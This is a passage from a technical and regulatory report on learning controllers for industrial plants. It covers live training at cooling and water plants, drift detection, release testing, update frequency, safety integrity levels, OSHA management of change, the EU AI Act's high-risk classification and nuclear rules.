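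The controller went on learning, but updated the model only when a prediction was wrong by more than twice its usual error, so that data from long periods of steady running wouldn't swamp the more informative data from the exploration. However, a faulty sensor could also produce errors large enough to trigger an update. The controller used the median of each group of sensors, which protects against one bad sensor in a group but not against a fault they share. Lazic and colleagues add that a controller used for a long time might need to explore again as equipment drifts or rare conditions occur.

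### Live training at industrial sites in 2025 and 2026

Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000 people, has since become the clearest industrial example. In June 2025, *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that software from RLCore, a local start-up, was adjusting the plant's cleaning chemicals and how often it washed its filters. Operators set the range of permitted changes.

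RLCore announced a commercial version, RLTune, in June 2026. The company says the software learns continuously on live water and wastewater plants, needs no simulator, and has improved chemical and energy consumption by 15 to 25%. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, the founders say it first warms up on one or two years of records. Operators can take manual control at any time, partly because they have information the software lacks, such as that a football game will raise demand.

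Amii's *From Research to Reality* says the system is active at three plants in Alberta and British Columbia and has raised efficiency by 10 to 20% a year. Amii is the Alberta research institute where RLCore's two technical founders are fellows, so this is not independent confirmation. A manager in Drayton Valley also says chemical use is down. None of these accounts describes a comparison like the alternate-day one at the cooling plants, or reports how often operators overrode the software. They show that a public waterworks has let a controller learn in service, but not how much it saved or how close it came to causing trouble.

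The hotel system that Ali and colleagues describe is built to retrain its valve controller every night on a small computer in the building. By November 2026, that controller had run only in shadow mode, on 104 units. It learned from commands issued by the building's existing controls, so it doesn't yet meet the definition of live training.

### Why these sites could tolerate exploration

At the cooling plants, the effects of a bad choice appeared and faded quickly. The learned part of BCOOLER only had to predict 15 minutes ahead, and the buildings warmed slowly enough for the old rule-based controller to take over before occupants became uncomfortable. The engineers could also accept a few small violations, because a permitted but poor setting wasted electricity or made the supply water slightly too warm.

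These conditions matter more than the algorithm. The steam setpoint on the distillation column would not meet the first condition, because the product takes an hour to respond and liquid may be falling from the trays before the level moves. A 15-minute prediction would miss both effects. Predictions over several hours would be less certain, and a controller as cautious as BCOOLER might then discard most of its options.

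Live learning is unsuitable for a chemical reactor that can overheat uncontrollably, because one exploratory action may be enough to destroy it. The danger is less obvious in a gas turbine or a boiler, where fatigue from temperature swings may not show for years and live training could reward the swings in the meantime.

Drayton Valley is harder to classify, because people drink the water. If every chemical dose within the operators' range is safe whatever the state of the plant, exploring within that range can waste money but can't make the water unsafe. If some doses are safe only for certain kinds of incoming water, a fixed range isn't enough, and the plant needs a filter on the controller's doses that takes the water's condition into account. RLCore hasn't published an explanation of how the operators chose their ranges.

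A strong backup controller, like the one that protected the robot Mao and colleagues trained, can partly compensate when mistakes have harsher consequences. But the backup needs a good physical model of the plant, and operators who have one can usually train the AI controller in simulation instead of on the live plant.

### Finding out what has drifted

Where a controller shouldn't explore on the live plant, engineers can update its policy in separate steps: detect a change, retrain the policy away from the plant, freeze the new version, test it, release it and keep the old one ready.

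Prediction errors give an early warning. If the column's model is still accurate, about 5% of its errors should be larger than twice their usual size, or roughly seven of the 144 decisions made each day. Twenty such errors a day for a week would suggest something has changed. Errors that are close together in time tend to be similar, so engineers should base the alarm threshold on past weeks of normal running rather than on the 5% figure alone.

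The right response to the alarm depends on the cause, which the alarm doesn't identify. A fouled heat exchanger may need cleaning, a new pump requires retraining the controller, and a drifting gauge needs repair before any retraining.

Luo and colleagues could check some of their sensors when only one chiller was running. The water leaving that chiller should have been at the same temperature as the water in the common pipe, so any steady difference came mostly from the sensors. In one case a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, and BCOOLER learned to set that chiller to 47 °F to get 45 °F water in the pipe.

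Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did save energy. But if a technician had then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would have produced water that was 2 °F too warm. Daily retraining might not have corrected this quickly, because one new day would make up only about 3% of a month's data. Maintenance staff therefore need to warn the controller's engineers before recalibrating anything, and the fallback controller can run the plant until the engineers have checked the policy.

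### Retraining, testing and releasing a new version

Retraining can be a large job, and Lademann and colleagues note that it generally includes a new search for good training settings. Engineers also have to decide how much old data to keep. If they keep too much, the latest changes hardly affect the policy, but if they keep too little, the policy may lose its ability to handle a summer storm when the last one was ten months ago.

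As a safeguard, Ali and colleagues penalise the new policy for differing from the one in service. Since the reference point moves with each release, small changes can still add up. A policy that shifted by 1 point a night could be 30 points from where it started after a month, so engineers should also limit how far a policy can move from the last version they tested in full.

Once training ends, engineers freeze the policy and test that exact file. The hotel system scores each candidate policy on days kept out of its training. One score measures how often the candidate's larger departures from the existing controller go in the physically sensible direction, such as opening a valve further when a room is too warm. Another compares the candidate's predicted rewards with what followed in the records. If the error is large, the scores that depend on those predictions are invalid.

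The column's new policy would then go back to the test rig, but repeating the whole 18-month programme for every update would make updates pointless. A plant could define a shorter route for small changes. For example, if the new version's steam setpoint stays within 0.2 tonnes an hour of the old one's across a full year of past readings, two weeks in shadow mode and a month in the narrow range might be enough. A larger change, or any new sensor or setting, would go through every stage. Legal duties may also apply to an update, even one the engineers consider small.

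A release should be easy to reverse. The hotel system swaps in the new file between decisions, reports which version is running, and can return to an earlier version by copying a file. But an old version may no longer suit the plant, for instance if it relies on a gauge that has since been replaced. Running the previous version in shadow mode alongside the new one would reveal such a problem before anyone needed to switch back.

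### How often to release updates

Each update to a controller can make it perform worse. In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) schedule updates to limit the expected number that perform worse than the policies they replace. Their method updates earlier and more often when improvements are clear, and waits longer when they are noisy. They tested it on synthetic and clinical-trial data, not on a plant.

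Updating the controller less often reduces the number of bad updates. If each new version had a 5% chance of being worse than the last, nightly releases would produce about 18 bad updates a year and monthly releases fewer than one. Each monthly version would also be based on more new data, so it should be less likely to be worse. Release tests can control the total risk over many updates. Tangri and Calliess do this by dividing a fixed error budget among the updates, but each test then needs a lot of data.

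Frequent updates also prevent engineers from measuring the effect of each version. Suppose the column's daily steam use varies by 5% for reasons unrelated to the controller, and a new version saves 2%. Engineers would need about 98 days under each version for an 80% chance of detecting the saving. If the policy changes every night, no version runs long enough, and engineers can only measure the updating process as a whole.

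### When continuous updating is defensible

Continuous updating does have one clear advantage, which is speed. If the plant changes every few days, a policy that takes two months to approve will always be out of date.

The hotel system shows how engineers can make continued learning safer. Besides the valve controller, it has a forecaster that predicts each unit's temperature and adjusts itself every five minutes. The software checks each reading for missing values, impossible temperatures and other faults before it can affect the forecaster, and limits how far any single update can move the model. On 18 months of data from one hotel, the forecaster's average errors were between 0.11 and 0.39 °C, depending on the type of unit, without any separate retraining.

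Those checks protect far better against a single bad reading than against a long run of false but plausible ones. During the three hours of false readings at Texas City, a model that updated every five minutes would have made about 36 updates in the wrong direction, each within its limit. A forecasting model with that fault would only give poor forecasts, but a controller might also act on them.

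The limits on the hotel's valves aren't learned, so training can't loosen them. Any plant that updates its policy continuously needs limits that are similarly separate from the policy, and an automatic return to the fallback controller. The thresholds for that return have to suit the process. Ali and colleagues would withdraw control automatically when the measured violation rate reached 60%, which may be acceptable for the temperature of a hotel room but would be far too high for a column.

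Many plants could compromise by freezing the policy and updating only a few of its inputs. Engineers could train the column's policy on heat-exchanger efficiencies from 70 to 100% and give it the current efficiency as an input. While the plant runs, software would estimate that efficiency from temperatures and flows. The policy would adapt to fouling without exploration, and it would only receive values within the range engineers had tested. If the estimate fell below 70%, the fallback controller would take over.

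| What changes in service | Where it is defensible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing between tested releases | A bad action could injure people or cause damage that takes months to show | Reactor, turbine, column near flooding |
| A few estimates within a tested range | The plant drifts in a known way that engineers can measure | Column with a fouling heat exchanger |
| The whole policy, daily, after automatic tests | Mistakes show within minutes, the old controller can recover, and small violations are acceptable | Cooling for offices and shops |
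| The whole policy, at every decision | Failures are cheap and staff can reset the equipment | Test rig |

A plant can also switch between the approaches in the table. For example, the column's engineers might allow a few days of approved exploration after installing a new heat exchanger, with extra staff in the control room, and then freeze the policy again.

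## Meeting safety standards and legal duties

Most safety rules are written for equipment that does not change after approval. A plant that updates its controller every night may therefore break the law, even with good technical safeguards, if the rules require a review of each new version before use. The requirements for a learning controller depend mainly on whether it runs the process or protects people from it, and on how it changes after approval.

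### Safety integrity levels and the separate trip

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system, such as the column's trip, responding correctly to danger. The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that do this, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Regulators and insurers often treat the two standards as the measure of good practice, although they aren't laws.

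Engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL). The bands below apply to functions that have to act no more than once a year, like most trips. For functions that have to act more often, the standards limit dangerous failures per hour instead. The last column shows how many independent tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the function meets the level's minimum requirement.

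| Level | Average chance of failing when needed | Failure-free tests |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 30,000 |

The column's trip fails one time in 100, on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. In the hazard study, random setpoints shortened the expected interval between overfills from 10,000 years to about 1,000. Restoring the 10,000-year interval would require a trip that fails only about one time in 1,000, on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Letting the controller explore could therefore oblige the owner to buy a better trip system.

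Under IEC 61511, the trip should be independent enough that no failure of the ordinary control system can disable it. Unless engineers build the control system to the safety standard too, they can't assume that it causes a dangerous situation less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), or that it reduces the risk from any hazard by more than a factor of ten. A learning controller that only adjusts setpoints doesn't need a safety integrity level (SIL), but its good record doesn't justify installing a weaker trip.

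AI inside the trip is much harder to justify. The current edition of IEC 61508 recommends against AI-based fault correction at SIL 2 and above. The more basic difficulty is showing that a learned trip is reliable. Engineers can calculate a conventional trip's chance of failure from the known failure rates of its sensor, relay and valve, and a reviewer can read its logic in one line. A learned trip's logic can't be read that way, so the case for it depends heavily on testing, and the results may not apply once the trip is updated.

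### The standards for AI in safety functions

The main guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The column's learning controller, backed by an independent trip, is an example of the second. TR 5469 is a technical report, which describes risks and methods without setting requirements, so a plant can't certify a controller against it.

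ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, should go further, since its Part 1 is titled "Requirements". BSI, the British standards body, says the scope is unchanged. The series was still in development in 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April, and BSI's catalogue still listed TR 5469 as current in August. Until the new series comes out, engineers have to base a safety case on IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, with TR 5469 as background.

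### Whether nightly retraining is a change that needs review

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, including most processes with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires written procedures for "management of change". Before any change to a process's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer has to consider:

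- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who has to authorise it

When a process changes, employees whose work is affected must receive training before the changed part starts up. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Management of change*, has almost the same wording.

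The exception is a "replacement in kind", a replacement that satisfies the design specification. OSHA (2006) confirmed in a letter that employers don't have to run the procedure for these replacements.

OSHA's process safety management rule dates from 1992 and doesn't mention learning software. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* can be read either way on whether retraining a control policy counts as a change. It lists "computer program revisions" and experimentation among the sources of change, and a retrained policy is arguably a revised program. But it also accepts that operators need flexibility within the established limits for pressure, temperature and flow, and calls for a review when operation goes outside them. On that reading, a new policy that picks different setpoints within the approved range is normal operation.

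An owner might also argue that each new policy is a replacement in kind. Whether this argument works depends on how the engineers wrote the specification. If it names one tested file, every retrained policy differs from it. If it accepts any policy that keeps the steam between 9 and 11 tonnes an hour and passes a fixed set of tests, a new version could satisfy it. But unlike two pumps built to the same specification, which behave almost identically, two policies that respect the same range may respond very differently to a surge of feed. The specification would have to cover the policy's behaviour as well as its range, and an inspector might still reject the argument.

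A cautious owner could put the updating procedure through a full review once, including the permitted range, the release tests and the steps for restoring the old version. Each new policy would then need only a short checklist, which is sufficient under OSHA's guidelines for changes with minor and well-understood effects. If two people spent half an hour on each checklist, nightly releases would take 365 hours of staff time a year and monthly releases 12. A policy that changed with every decision, once every ten minutes, would have 52,560 versions a year. Nobody could check each one, so the owner would have to persuade OSHA that the learning itself was part of the approved process.

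Changes such as a wider steam range or new alarm settings clearly need the full procedure, and so does a temporary trial. OSHA warns in its guidelines that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent if they have no time limit. A few days of approved exploration should therefore have an end date and a plan for restoring the previous policy.

### When the EU treats a plant controller as high-risk

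The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. They must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight, accuracy and robustness. High-risk systems include those their providers intend as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

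The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so a controller described as an optimiser may still be a safety component.

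The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would narrow the category further by interpreting it to cover only organisations that an EU country has formally identified as critical. The category would include natural gas treatment but not oil refining, so the same learning controller could be high-risk at a gas plant and outside the category at a refinery. A synthetic-rubber plant like the one at Yokkaichi isn't in any of the listed sectors.

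A controller outside those sectors may still be high-risk if it is a safety component in a product that already has EU safety rules, such as pressure equipment. The European Commission's draft guidelines on Annex I (2026) describe this second route. The July regulation moved machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements and required the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

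Under the draft guidelines, AI that triggers a safe stop in a dangerous condition is a safety component, but AI that only improves efficiency or cost is not. Requiring a person to approve each output doesn't by itself change the classification. Yet the Commission classes an AI system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk and excludes a traffic-analysis platform that doesn't directly trigger changes. By analogy, an AI controller that adjusts setpoints in closed loop is more likely to be high-risk than one that only advises.

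These examples carry limited weight. The European Commission's draft guidelines on general principles (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The draft also predates the July amendment.

None of these high-risk duties applied yet in December 2026. The July regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which could affect a municipal water works.

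### Learning that the provider planned in advance

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

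Under Article 43(4) of the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must have assessed them in advance.

Nobody can list a policy's future internal settings in advance, so the open question is how exact the description has to be. A statement that the controller will improve with experience would hardly count. A stronger description for the column would include these commitments:

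- The steam stays between 9 and 11 tonnes an hour.
- Across a year of past readings, no version differs by more than 0.2 tonnes an hour from the last one that engineers tested in full.
- Every version passes the same release tests, and the fallback controller takes over if one fails.

For critical infrastructure, providers generally do the assessment themselves, so a vague plan might go unnoticed until an authority asks for the documents or something goes wrong. If the plant's own engineers make a substantial modification, the plant takes on the provider's duties. The July regulation generally requires the original supplier to help by providing documentation, technical access and information about known failure modes.

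It is unclear whether nightly updates end the exemption for a controller installed before December 2027. An earlier recital treats a "significant change" in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But such a controller may never have had a conformity assessment in which its provider could declare future learning.

The Act also affects staged trials, because its exemption for research and development doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Before approval, a provider can test a high-risk system on a live plant under a real-world testing plan for up to six months, with one possible extension of six more. The example programme for the column spends 12 months in the wider closed-loop stage alone. If that controller were high-risk, its provider would probably have to complete the conformity assessment partway through the trials.

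### Nuclear plants

The Commission's draft guidelines leave AI safety components in nuclear energy production to nuclear law, although the electrical side of a nuclear station could still come under the AI Act. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the authority. In September 2024, the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which offers principles but sets no binding rules.

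An older NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, sets the firmer limit on a controller that keeps changing. It allows a licensee to change the plant described in its safety analysis without prior approval only if the change passes several tests. For instance, the change must not raise the likelihood of a safety-related malfunction more than minimally, or make a new type of accident possible. If the safety analysis covered a controller that retrained every night, the licensee would seem to need to evaluate each version, or to write a single evaluation covering every version the training could produce. That single evaluation would be very hard to write for a policy that can change freely. An optimiser on equipment that the analysis doesn't describe might not need these evaluations.

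### An optimiser and a shutdown system compared

Suppose a company runs the same gas treatment process in Texas and in an EU country that has identified the company as a critical entity. One AI system adjusts a column's steam setpoint. Another is part of the shutdown system and determines when to close the feed and steam valves.

| Rules | Setpoint optimiser | AI in the shutdown system |
|---|---|---|
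| IEC 61511 | No SIL, provided the trip is independent | Must meet the trip's SIL; engineers analyse the effect on safety before each modification |
| OSHA | Review before operating outside the approved range; unclear for retraining within it | Review before a change to the trip logic; documented inspections and tests |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | High-risk only if its failure would endanger health and safety | High-risk, because its purpose is protection |
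| EU AI Act, on continued learning | If high-risk, changes assessed in advance need no new assessment | The same, but each version must also meet the SIL |

It is unclear how the word "endanger" applies to the optimiser. A bad setpoint harms someone only if the trip also fails, and the Commission's draft tells providers to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, but doesn't specify how reliable the backup must be. The column's trip stops 99 in 100 of the dangerous rises that reach it, yet random setpoints still made overfills ten times as frequent. Providers could reasonably disagree about whether the trip makes the optimiser harmless or leaves it high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the test based on consequences can catch systems that seem unrelated to safety. The hazard study is the best evidence for either conclusion, so the provider should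 keep it with the classification.

High-risk status would also require the provider to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to property, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A trip that stops the plant for a day but causes no damage might not qualify.

The shutdown AI is easier to classify but much harder to approve. If it had to fail no more than one time in 1,000, each new version would need about 3,000 failure-free tests. Retraining it nightly would therefore require more than a million tests a year. A fast simulator could run that many, but the results would be only as reliable as the simulator. Live training would add little, because a shutdown system needed once in ten years would get only one real example in that time.

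A more practical design leaves the independent conventional trip in place and allows the AI only to request an additional, earlier shutdown. A faulty AI could then stop the plant unnecessarily, at a cost of perhaps $1 million each time, but it couldn't prevent the conventional trip from acting. The AI might well still count as high-risk in the EU, because triggering a safe stop is one of the Commission's examples of a safety function.
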